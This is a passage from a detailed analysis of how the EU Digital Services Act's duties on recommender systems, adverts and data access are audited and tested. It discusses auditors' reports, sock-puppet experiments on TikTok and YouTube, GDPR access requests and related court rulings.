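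KPMG reached a negative conclusion on TikTok's controls, although according to Fabbri these differ only marginally from Instagram's and YouTube's. KPMG reasoned that an option to "modify or influence" the main parameters must be a tool that users operate deliberately and that acts on those parameters. It therefore didn't count keyword filters, which only remove videos from the pool, or language settings, or the non-personalised feed, which it treated as a separate experience. Instagram and YouTube would probably have failed by this standard too.

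KPMG's reading is stricter than the text of the article, which requires platforms to describe "any options" but doesn't clearly require them to create new ones. EY's leniency is easier to defend on the controls than on the reasons for relative importance, because the article explicitly requires platforms to give those reasons.

Fabbri calls the overall result minimal compliance. The platforms offered no substantive interpretation of the legal terms, and most of the controls they listed were ordinary buttons such as follow, mute and "not interested". These let users reject a post, but few let them choose what the feed favours. In its response to the audit, TikTok promised to assess its processes and strengthen its controls "as appropriate". It repeated that sentence throughout the document, even for duties unrelated to feeds.

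Definitions of other terms also differed. According to Chapman, Pinterest took "directly and easily accessible" to mean that the option first appears as a pop-up and is one click away. Facebook's definition referred to "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points", and Snap's to tools available to "all users". A control six menus deep might meet Snap's definition if all users had it. TikTok redacted its definition, so readers can't tell what standard it had to meet. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors also understood the duty to let influencers label paid posts in different ways, but passed all eight platforms studied.

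### What auditors can vouch for

Auditors have a reasonable case for relying on platforms' definitions. The Commission has given little guidance on how to test the DSA's undefined terms, and its audit rules require auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform. A firm could use its professional judgement to set its own threshold, but the Commission or a court could later contradict it. EY's contract with Meta excludes legal interpretation.

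Auditors can also check whether a platform's explanation of its recommendations is true. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender models, which people outside Google cannot see through a browser, and found that the main parameters matched the published ones.

Holznagel objects that auditing Meta against its own definitions tests whether it complies with its own reading of the law. He expects auditors who interpret the DSA for themselves to disagree with one another, as lower courts do, and thinks this would help settle what the law requires. He also points to a clause in which EY declines to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. EY could therefore confirm that Google's explanation matched the code without giving assurance on how the system behaves. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording.

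Timing is another weakness. Recommender systems retrain on new data all the time, and Solarova and colleagues argue that a check made on a single day quickly goes out of date. KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't assess every change TikTok had made during the year.

But timing doesn't explain the most striking miss. EY passed Facebook and Instagram on Article 38, although anyone who chose the chronological feed would have been returned to the profiled feed after closing and reopening the app. Holznagel thinks EY didn't check for this because it never worked out whether the law requires a choice to last. He also found no sign of large-scale testing, such as sending a platform many reports of illegal content and tracking its replies, though evaluators had already done this under an earlier German law.

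### Investigations and changes of auditor

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating them. These included the duties on clear terms, statements of reasons, complaints, deceptive design and filing in the Transparency Database. Facebook users therefore could not learn from the audit whether the notices they receive comply with the law.

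EY argued that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. This argument followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty, and notes that EY itself reported Meta's full cooperation.

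FTI, by contrast, reached conclusions on X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same duties, and some were negative. X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data practices but never produced the document. FTI also thought X should have considered whether its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people created risks, instead of treating it purely as a safeguard.

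X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the second audit. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

The switch doesn't prove that X wanted a milder auditor. Other EU audit rules require companies to change firms periodically, and staying with one firm for years carries a risk of dependence. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Negative findings don't always lead a platform to replace its auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in two consecutive years. Still, a platform that wanted a milder auditor could get one by switching.

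Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about companies that develop advanced AI models, but the safeguards it proposes would also suit platforms. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and could set their own criteria. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable firm.

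### The later rounds

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits TikTok, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The table shows the share of services with a negative conclusion on duties that matter directly to users.

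| Duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people the decision on content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Statements of reasons (Article 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Telling users the outcome of a complaint (Article 20(5)) | 15% | 24% |
| Filing in the Transparency Database (Article 24(5)) | 26% | 14% |
| Deceptive design (Article 25) | 26% | 5% |
| Recommender systems (Articles 27 and 38) | 13–25% | 0% |

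Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, even though the companies they audit pay them. The most common failure in the table is a message that never arrived, arrived late or left out how to appeal, and auditors can count such failures. They reached almost no negative conclusions on deceptive design and recommender systems, where they must first decide what the law means.

Part of the improvement is probably real. Auditors reported that platforms now disclose their main parameters, though many still don't explain in enough detail how they weigh those parameters. But the overall shares leave out every duty on which auditors reached no conclusion. X went from negative conclusions under FTI to none under BDO, so some of the drop reflects a change of auditor. The set of services also changed, with four new ones. KPMG says that about half of the services moved from negative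 to "positive with comments" on recommender systems, which can't be right if at most a quarter had been negative.

TikTok kept KPMG as its auditor, and KPMG no longer reached negative conclusions on Article 27. The totals don't show whether TikTok improved its controls or KPMG interpreted the article less strictly. On Article 38, only one service received no conclusion and none received a negative one, so at least one of Meta's two apps almost certainly passed again. The reports came out weeks after Amsterdam judges ruled against Meta over the reverting feed, and months after Holznagel criticised EY for missing it.

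Auditors' methods changed little. They continued to use substantive or mixed testing for recommender systems, and some still didn't specify how they had tested each duty. Auditors also treated open investigations inconsistently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because so many were open, while EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason.

The third round of audit reports began to appear in late November 2026 and is still incomplete. It adds an EU code on disinformation, for the companies that signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Auditors can also use the Commission's non-binding July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as an outside benchmark. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now measure their own child protection against these guidelines. Fabbri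 expects auditors to keep disagreeing about Article 27 unless regulators issue guidelines or standards for that as well.

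## Testing the services from outside

Anyone with a Facebook or Instagram account could have spotted the reverting feed that EY missed. Researchers testing from outside use a service as a customer would, record what it does, and compare that with what the law requires and what the company tells its users. They do some of this by hand, screen by screen, and the rest with simulated accounts, or sock puppets. They usually run these accounts with software, so they know everything each account has done.

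### Accounts that differ in one thing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a setting changes what people see. Watching one account before and after the switch won't answer this, because its feed would have changed anyway. The researcher needs accounts that are alike in everything except the setting:

1. Create several accounts with the same age, country, language and viewing history.
2. Change one thing on some of them.
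3. Run them all at the same time, since the supply of videos changes by the hour.
4. Log every item each account receives, in order.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh accounts.
6. Compare the changed accounts with the unchanged ones, and the unchanged ones with each other.

People often forget to compare two identical accounts, whose recommendations can also differ. In an invented example, two identical accounts share 70% of their recommendations, while a third account, with one setting changed, shares 55% with the first. The third account's feed differs from the first by 45%, but 30% would have differed without the change, so the effect of the setting is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points.

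One run could also be a fluke. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows five runs with the same averages.

| Run | Two identical accounts share | Changed and unchanged accounts share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% | 3 points |
| 2 | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 7 points |
| 4 | 78% | 55% | 23 points |
| 5 | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Average | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

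A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported almost no effect, and one who did only the second would have reported a large one. The differences have a standard deviation of 10.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$15 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{10.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 15 \pm 13$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier for five runs. The setting almost certainly does something, but the effect could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. Twenty runs with the same spread would narrow that to roughly 10 to 20.

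### Does "Not Interested" work?

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, applied this design to the controls on TikTok's main feed. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting).

In the first stage, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. A baseline account skipped every video. The feed adapted quickly. For the cooking account, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for the baseline account. For the sports betting account, 89 were about sports betting, compared with 3 for the baseline.

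The researchers then needed several accounts with exactly this history. Because accounts that start out identical soon diverge, they copied the history instead. They recorded the messages the app sends TikTok about what an account has watched, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. To check the method, they copied one cooking account four times. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts did.

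In the second stage, some copies skipped every video on the topic and others marked each one "Not Interested". A preliminary trial on cooking also included copies that kept watching the cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the copies that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button, about the same as for an account with no history. In the main experiment, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

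The button works, though TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. Kaplan and colleagues slightly overstate their statistical confidence because they treated the 400 videos that two accounts saw as 400 independent observations, when each video an account watches affects the next ones. They also used GPT-3.5 to decide which videos were on topic, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. That lowers every account's count and makes the gaps between accounts look smaller than they are.

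The third stage is harder to interpret. One account in each pair kept rejecting the topic while the other began to watch it again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the one that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs. This happened less often after "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse and treat it as a failing of the platform. But watching cooking videos to the end signals to TikTok that the user wants more of them. No account stopped pressing the button and went on skipping, so the experiment can't show whether a rejection wears off by itself. The result matters more for someone trying to avoid betting videos, who may find that a short lapse fills the feed with them again. Relapse was less common for betting than for the other topics, occurring in two of the five runs after skipping.

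### Testing whether a feed really ignores the user's history

The same method could test the non-profiled option that Article 38 requires, but only with a different comparison. Solarova and colleagues suggest observing whether choosing the option changes anything, but this is a weak test because a feed can change a great deal and still use the user's history.

A stricter test uses accounts with different histories. In another invented example, one account has watched only football and another only cooking, and their profiled feeds share 10% of their videos. Both then switch to the non-profiled option. If the platform now ignores their histories, their feeds should overlap about as much as those of two accounts with identical histories, which was 70% in the earlier example. If the overlap is only 55%, the platform is probably still using something it learned about the accounts.

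The accounts must match on whatever the option may legitimately use, which varies by platform. *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* (Pershan and McCrosky, 2023) reports that in August 2023 TikTok promised videos popular in the user's area and around the world, while Meta promised Stories and Reels from the people a user follows, newest first. A test of TikTok's option therefore needs accounts in the same place, and a test of Meta's needs accounts that follow the same people.

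### Checking whether an explanation is true

Outsiders can rarely check whether a platform's explanation is true, but they can use a simulated account to check one that refers to the user's own behaviour. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used such accounts to collect a large set of TikTok videos with the reasons TikTok gave for recommending them. It compared each reason with the video's details and with what the account had done. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the accounts in that study only watched videos, while others liked, shared or followed.

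Mousavi and colleagues reported that TikTok gave one account that had never commented on anything the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Solarova and colleagues later repeated this figure as a finding about accounts in general. The single account shows that TikTok's explanations could be plainly false, but not how often they are false for ordinary users, most of whom have probably commented on something. Some reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country, were so general that they appeared in every explanation.

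The method is much better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. If TikTok says it showed an account a cooking video because the account had commented on others, the account may well have commented, but the video may have appeared because of what the account watched. To find out, researchers would need to compare matched accounts, only some of which comment, and see whether commenting changes the feed. If they only check whether the user did what the explanation says, a platform could pass by listing everything the user has ever done.

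Article 27 doesn't require platforms to explain each video, but TikTok did. Users who believed its false explanations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how to change their feeds.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test. Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier TikTok experiments in 2025, but they borrowed only a way of comparing hashtags from this one. The explanations had disappeared from TikTok by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, so a new team could no longer check whether the explanations had become more accurate.

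### Counting the steps to a choice

Much of what Articles 27 and 38 require is visible on the screen, so researchers can test it by using the services. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 places where an app explains or lets users influence a decision about recommendations, adverts or moderation. They saved screenshots of each one and counted the actions needed to reach it. The median was two actions for menus attached to a post, four for settings pages and five for policy pages.

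Only 9% of the explanations and controls for recommendations appeared next to the content, compared with 36% of those for adverts. Among the items that let users do something, 86% didn't explain how far the action would reach or how long it would last, so a person who taps "see less" isn't told whether it applies for a day or permanently. Guo and Wei treat their counts as snapshots, because apps differ between regions, accounts and test groups.

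Besides counting steps, a tester should check whether the choice of the non-profiled option lasts and what the user gives up by making it. To test whether it lasts, the tester selects the option, moves to another part of the app, closes and reopens the app, logs out and back in, updates the app, and checks again after a week, noting each time which feed appears. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by Design* (2026) reports that Amsterdam judges objected to Meta's design partly because choosing again at every visit causes "choice fatigue". To find out what the user gives up, the tester lists the features that work before the switch and tries each one again afterwards.

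In March 2026 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, complained to the Belgian regulator about how YouTube offers a feed without profiling. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) describes an inspection of the website and mobile apps that February. Users could reach this feed only by switching off YouTube History, the list that lets people find videos they have watched. The screens for setting up a new account let people choose not to save this history, but didn't mention that a non-profiled feed existed or that this was the only way to reach it. They did warn that tailored recommendations would suffer on the YouTube homepage and in other Google products. EDRi argues that Article 38 of the Digital Services Act adds to the requirements of Article 27, so the option must be "directly and easily accessible" from the feed.

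EDRi (2026) writes in a public statement that people who switch off YouTube's default recommendations get a blank screen and lose their watch history. It wants YouTube to provide a real replacement that is separate from the history function and can be reached from the front page or the first level of the menu.

YouTube replied that its controls are "clear, accessible and meaningful". According to The Brussels Times' *YouTube accused in EU of having 'manipulative' homepage*, a spokesperson said that users can turn profiling on or off, and can get recommendations without profiling through topic channels, the Subscriptions tab and channel pages. This is a fair answer to the claim that no alternative exists, since the Subscriptions tab works much like the chronological feeds on other platforms. It is a weaker answer on the homepage, because the homepage is a recommender system and Article 38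 requires an option without profiling for each one. TikTok's 2023 announcement suggests that a page of popular videos would be feasible.

The blank page may depend on the account. TechRadar's *Got a blank YouTube homepage?* describes a YouTube policy of showing no recommendations when watch history is off and the account has no significant earlier history. If that policy still applied in February 2026, a new account would see an empty page, while an old account that had paused its history without deleting it might still get recommendations, presumably based on its earlier viewing. Neither would be a real non-profiled feed. A thorough test would therefore use a new account, an old one with its history paused and an old one with its history deleted. The complaint doesn't separate these cases, and EDRi's claim that switching off the history erases it seems to conflict with the policy. Anyone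 can easily check the complaint's central claim, though, which matters because EDRi is a campaigning organisation and chose its own evidence.

### Adverts aimed at minors

Article 28(2) bans profiled adverts to users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Solarova and colleagues, who found the auditors' evidence on this duty thin, propose a test with two groups of simulated users, one aged 14 to 17 and one aged 18 to 25. The groups have the same mix of interests (such as beauty, gaming and fitness), genders and EU countries. Each account builds a history by searching for its topic and watching the results, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days. The researchers count the adverts related to each account's interest. If the minors don't receive statistically significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults, Solarova and colleagues conclude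 that the platform is profiling minors.

That last rule is flawed because a small test will often miss a real difference. In these invented results, the platform behaves the same way both times.

| Adverts seen per group | On the adult's topic | On the minor's topic | Significant difference? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 (30%) | 10 (20%) | No | Minors are profiled |
| 500 | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | Yes | Minors are not profiled |

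Under this rule, whether the company is found to have broken the law depends on how long the researchers ran their bots. A platform can also pass if it profiles minors slightly less than adults, although the ban allows no profiling of minors. A platform that profiles nobody would fail, because minors and adults would see the same share.

A comparison among minors would work better. If 14-year-olds with a gaming history see gaming adverts more often than 14-year-olds with a beauty history, their past behaviour is affecting the adverts, whatever adverts adults see. This could still happen without profiling if the platform places gaming adverts beside gaming videos. To rule that out, all the accounts should watch the same videos on the days when the researchers count adverts.

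Solarova and colleagues suggest running a similar test on the ban on targeting by sensitive data, though it would be harder to blame the company for a positive result. Pershan and McCrosky explain why with a made-up advert that short-haired people click more often. A system that has data only on hair length will learn to show the advert to short-haired people, and so mostly to men, without any data on gender. A test can show that two groups see different adverts, but it can't by itself show that the platform uses the banned data.

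### Advert repositories and AI labels

Outsiders have no complete list of a platform's adverts to check its public repository against, so they need adverts they know ran. They can collect these with simulated accounts that scroll through the platform. About a quarter of the items shown to Mosnar and colleagues' accounts on TikTok were adverts, so a session of 250 videos would yield about 60 to look up. Even if the repository held all 60, it could still be omitting up to about 5% of adverts. To test the details, researchers can buy an advert and compare the published targeting criteria and audience with the ones they chose. The Commission based its decision against X partly on faults in the company's repository.

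One search isn't enough to test an advert repository, as a study of a different tool shows. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) examined the search function that YouTube provides for software, which many researchers use to collect videos, by running eleven queries every week for six months. Identical queries returned different videos from week to week, and the number of videos they could retrieve for a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on YouTube. A tester who checked only recent videos would have missed this drop. Researchers testing an advert repository should therefore look up the same adverts again after a few weeks and months, particularly since platforms must keep them for a year after the last showing.

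Labels for AI-generated content pose the same problem of knowing what should be there. To measure what share of the AI images on Instagram lack a label, researchers must first identify the AI images. They can avoid this by generating the images themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The AI Act's marking duty did not yet apply, so this result was a baseline rather than a rate of breach. Now that the duty applies in full, the same test would measure compliance.

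A fuller test would follow the image after it leaves the generator. The researcher would check the file for a mark, then crop, compress and screenshot the image and check again, and finally post each version to see whether the platform shows users a label. If no label appears, the earlier checks show whether the generator or the platform failed. It is hard to confirm that the original file has no mark, because some marks can be read only with the company's own detector.

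### Noise, bans and short-lived results

Simulated users are much simpler than people. One might watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else for days, while real users have many interests and change their minds. Solarova and colleagues concede that researchers design most scenarios by intuition, and that these cover only a small part of what people do. The results are still good evidence of what a system can do to a user who behaves in a certain way, but they give little indication of how many users are affected.

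Noise is a bigger problem than the 70% example suggests. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two identical TikTok accounts side by side in early 2025, the feeds were on average only 10% alike, measured by the hashtags that pairs of videos shared. An earlier study had found 35% similarity. When identical accounts differ this much, researchers can detect a change only if it is large or they run the test many times.

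The choice of measure can matter as much as the data. Mosnar and colleagues compared American accounts with accounts in other countries. On the strict measure, the American accounts were 25% to 38% alike and the others about a tenth as much. On a lenient measure that required only one matching hashtag, the American accounts were 80% to 90% alike and the others about 65%. Researchers could use the same data to report either that location transforms the feed or that it makes a modest difference. The 25% to 38% figure also doesn't fit well with the 10% from the noise test, so the baseline is uncertain too. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

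Platforms also fight bots, with good reason, and can't easily tell a researcher's bots from a propagandist's. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts during the study and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned them so fast that the test was impossible. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* used a small farm of real phones, and only 323 of its 567 attempted experiments met the quality threshold. If a platform bans some kinds of account more than others, the remaining accounts give a skewed picture.

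A platform can also ignore some of an account's actions while the account keeps working. Mosnar and colleagues found this when they made GDPR requests for the data TikTok held on their own accounts. The viewing history matched the accounts' activity almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. Earlier studies had found that following creators influenced the feed most, while the new one found that watching did. The data requests took little effort and showed that the new result may be because the follows never reached the recommender.

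Creating fake accounts may break a platform's terms. Mosnar and colleagues, who involved lawyers and ethicists, argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits fake accounts for research on systemic risks. But the provision covers publicly accessible data on the platform, and a company could object that a feed made for one invented user isn't public. Research on a narrower question, such as whether a settings button works, may not concern a systemic risk. Kaplan and colleagues went further than most by bypassing the app's protection against interception and imitating its messages to TikTok. They needed to do this to copy an account's history, so a strict reading of the terms would rule out some of the best-controlled experiments.

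Even a sound result goes out of date. Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat the earlier studies, partly because TikTok's pages changed several times while they worked, one team's code lacked essential parts, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. They couldn't always tell whether a new result reflected a new algorithm, new videos or a different method. They published their own code and data and recommend repeating the same test at intervals, which would let a regulator see whether a platform had changed after a complaint.

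## Asking for information and recording what is refused

Mosnar and colleagues found the gaps in TikTok's records of their test accounts by making access requests under the GDPR. Other laws let business users, researchers, auditors and regulators request other information. Testers can measure how companies respond to these requests, counting refusals and incomplete answers as results.

### Who may ask for what

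| Who | What the law gives them | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| User | The main parameters of recommender systems, reasons for restrictions, their own data, the logic of significant automated decisions | Other people's cases and, usually, the weight of each signal |
| Business user | The main ranking parameters and why some weigh more than others | The algorithm, and details that would help people manipulate results |
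| The public | Audit reports, transparency reports, the Transparency Database, the advert repository | Passages that the company removes as confidential |
| Approved researcher | Public data in bulk, and specified internal data if a regulator agrees | Research on systemic risks in the EU |
| Paid auditor | All data relevant to the audit, entry to premises, answers to questions | Confidential details stay out of the published report |
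| Regulator | The data it needs to check compliance, and an explanation of the design, logic and testing of algorithms | Professional secrecy |

Officials can get more detail about how a system works than the people it affects. A user whose posts have stopped reaching people can read a paragraph in the terms about what the feed takes into account, while an official in Dublin or Brussels can make the company explain the algorithm. Users can, however, get personal data that the public can't, such as records of their own viewing.

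Access to data also depends on its purpose. Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2024) note in *Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act* that regulators get data to check compliance, while researchers get it to detect and understand systemic risks. A researcher who only wants to know whether a platform sends its notices would have to present missing notices as a risk to, for example, freedom of expression.

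Scott and Jahangir describe the public risk and audit reports as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. They present a search tool that lets an AI assistant find passages in the reports and cite the page. The tool helps journalists and researchers more than a user who wants to know what happened to one post.

### The reasons companies give

Companies can object on trade secret grounds under nearly all of these laws. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, access shouldn't harm trade secrets, but protecting them can't justify refusing all information. The objection is strongest against publishing the exact weights in a ranking formula, which a competitor could copy. It's hard to see what a competitor would learn from the reason for one person's suspension.

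Another objection is that spammers would exploit the details. The Platform-to-Business Regulation addresses this by excusing platforms from disclosing information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. If a platform revealed that it hides any account after five reports in an hour, hostile users would know how many reports to send. But telling people which of their posts triggered a restriction helps spammers little, because they can already find out by posting variants and watching which ones disappear.

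Platforms have also argued that researchers can't keep sensitive data safe. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. This is a good reply when researchers want data that is on sale, but a weaker one when they want internal logs that no customer can buy.

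Other people's privacy limits what a user can demand. Someone who asks why a post was removed may be trying to find out who reported it. The company can usually black out that person's name and send the rest.

Finally, companies can't justify withholding detail from someone who asks for it by saying that it would only confuse people. A short summary should come first, since hardly anyone would read all 442 signals in Meta's system cards for Instagram.

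### Turning a request into a test

The tester's main work is to list, before sending the request, what the service must hold, based on what the account has done, what the app displays and what the law says a reply must contain. Once it receives the request, the company has one month to answer. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex, provided it explains the delay within the first month. The tester logs the date of the request, any identity check and each part of the reply, so that a half-complete file sent on day 28 isn't recorded as a full answer.

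The next table shows how the comparison might look for an invented video app.

| Expected item | Why the service should have it | Reply | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | The tester watched 300 | 298 videos with dates | Supplied, nearly complete |
| Likes | The tester liked 40 videos | Nothing | Missing without explanation |
| Inferred interests | The settings page lists "camping" | Number codes without a key | Supplied but unintelligible |
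| Companies that received the data | Article 15 requires it | "Advertising partners" | Too vague |
| Data behind a removed post | The app sent a notice | "We can't share this for security reasons" | Refused, with a reason |

Naming only "advertising partners" is usually not enough under a 2023 ruling about the Austrian postal service. The EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to the actual identity of the recipients of their data, unless the company can't identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

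A missing item doesn't prove that the company is hiding something. It may never have stored the likes, or it may have deleted them. The tester should therefore write again and ask about the likes specifically. If the company replies that it holds none, a regulator then has a statement it can check.

Large platforms mostly produce these files automatically, so if likes, for example, are missing from the files of ten very different accounts, they are probably missing from most people's files. This doesn't hold for small companies where staff answer each request by hand.

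An access request could also test whether profiling stops when a user switches to the non-profiled feed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while this option is on. A tester could request the data, switch to the non-profiled feed, use the app for a month and request the data again. New entries in the list of inferred interests would suggest that profiling had continued. An unchanged list would be weaker evidence that it had stopped, because the company might not include every inference in the file.

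### What companies leave out

In *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Between 19% and 26% of the vendors were unreachable or never replied. Vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, depending on the round. This share rose when the GDPR took effect, then fell again. The authors blame this partly on vendors handling requests by hand over email.

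Automation ensures that people who request their data get a reply, but not that the reply is complete. The Vienna privacy group noyb tested eight streaming services in 2019 and reported that none had answered fully. DAZN and SoundCloud hadn't replied at all, while larger services offered quick downloads that left out information the GDPR requires, such as who had received the data. noyb campaigns on privacy and went on to file complaints, so it had reason to look for faults, but anyone with an account could repeat the test.

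Researchers have since come to depend on these downloads for data donation studies, in which people request their own data from a platform and pass some or all of it to researchers. Often, software on the person's own computer first removes whatever the study doesn't need. In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) compared what the law requires of these files with the experience of social scientists who had run such studies. They identified 14 challenges and traced most of them to platforms not complying with the law. Platforms didn't tell people enough about when and how they could get their data, didn't explain what the variables in the files measured, and left out data they processed.

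Hase and colleagues pooled the experience of people who had run into problems, so their study shows what goes wrong but not how often. Donors are also volunteers, so they are a poor sample of a platform's users. If every donated file has the same gap, comparing the files won't reveal it. To detect such a gap, researchers need an independent record of account activity, which simulated accounts provide.

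The fields in donated files also show some of what a platform records. In *The Great Data Standoff*, Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) combined donations with TikTok's documentation and its data service for researchers to map the categories of data available for studying the platform. Their case was the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which one candidate is said to have benefited from amplification by TikTok.

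### What the courts require

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received contradicted the rating, because it suggested that her creditworthiness was very good.

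The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

This ruling helps anyone measuring compliance, because an account of the procedure actually applied has to be true. Researchers can also test the kind of explanation the Court suggested. If a platform tells a seller that two fewer complaints would have prevented the suspension, researchers can check whether sellers with two fewer complaints kept their accounts.

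The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. It found Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because that law, as a general rule, ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret. So when a company refuses an explanation as a trade secret, a tester should ask whether it has submitted the material to the authority or a court, as the Court requires.

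Drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola had won similar arguments in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, after losing most of their claims in a lower court two years earlier. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in these closures, so it treated them as automated decisions that Uber had to explain. Ola had to explain, among other things, the fraud risk score it gave drivers. The court rejected the companies' trade secret defence and required them to disclose the main criteria and how each affected the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the decisions were correct.

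Winning in court didn't immediately get the drivers their explanations. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April order properly. The drivers had first gone to court in 2020, so a study that records only whether people eventually receive an explanation would miss three years of delay.

Danny Mekić had two court cases against X in 2024, one under the DSA and one over X's answer to his GDPR access request, which hadn't told him what X had done to his account or why. In the second case, the Amsterdam judges treated the hidden restriction on his account as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used X for his work. They ordered X to give him the missing data and an explanation, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X appealed, and the two sides returned to court in 2025.

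His case suggests a way to study shadow banning, which other sources barely cover. Researchers could recruit people who suspect that X has hidden their accounts, have them all send the same request, and use a second account to check whether each one appears in search. If a user is missing from search but receives a file that records no restriction, that would be strong evidence of an incomplete answer.

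An ordinary feed probably falls outside this right because its effects on a person aren't significant enough. But the EDPB writes that it can't rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system is a "decision" in the GDPR's sense, notably when it can have serious consequences. Repeatedly showing someone content about self-harm might meet that condition.

### A possible limit on requests made for research

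As of December 2026, no EU amendment has narrowed the right of access. The Digital Omnibus would narrow it if the Parliament and the national governments adopt the Commission's November 2025 text. A company could then refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The text would also lower the standard of proof, since the company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

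At present a person's motive for requesting their data doesn't matter. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German dentist had to give a patient a free copy of his records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against her. Someone who requests data to test a platform, or to donate it to a university, arguably also has a purpose other than data protection. The Commission's clause mainly targets people who send requests to provoke a mistake and then claim compensation, and a court might well decide that honest research isn't abuse. But a platform could refuse first and leave the researchers to argue the point, and few data donors would sue to get their data.

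### Researchers' requests for public data

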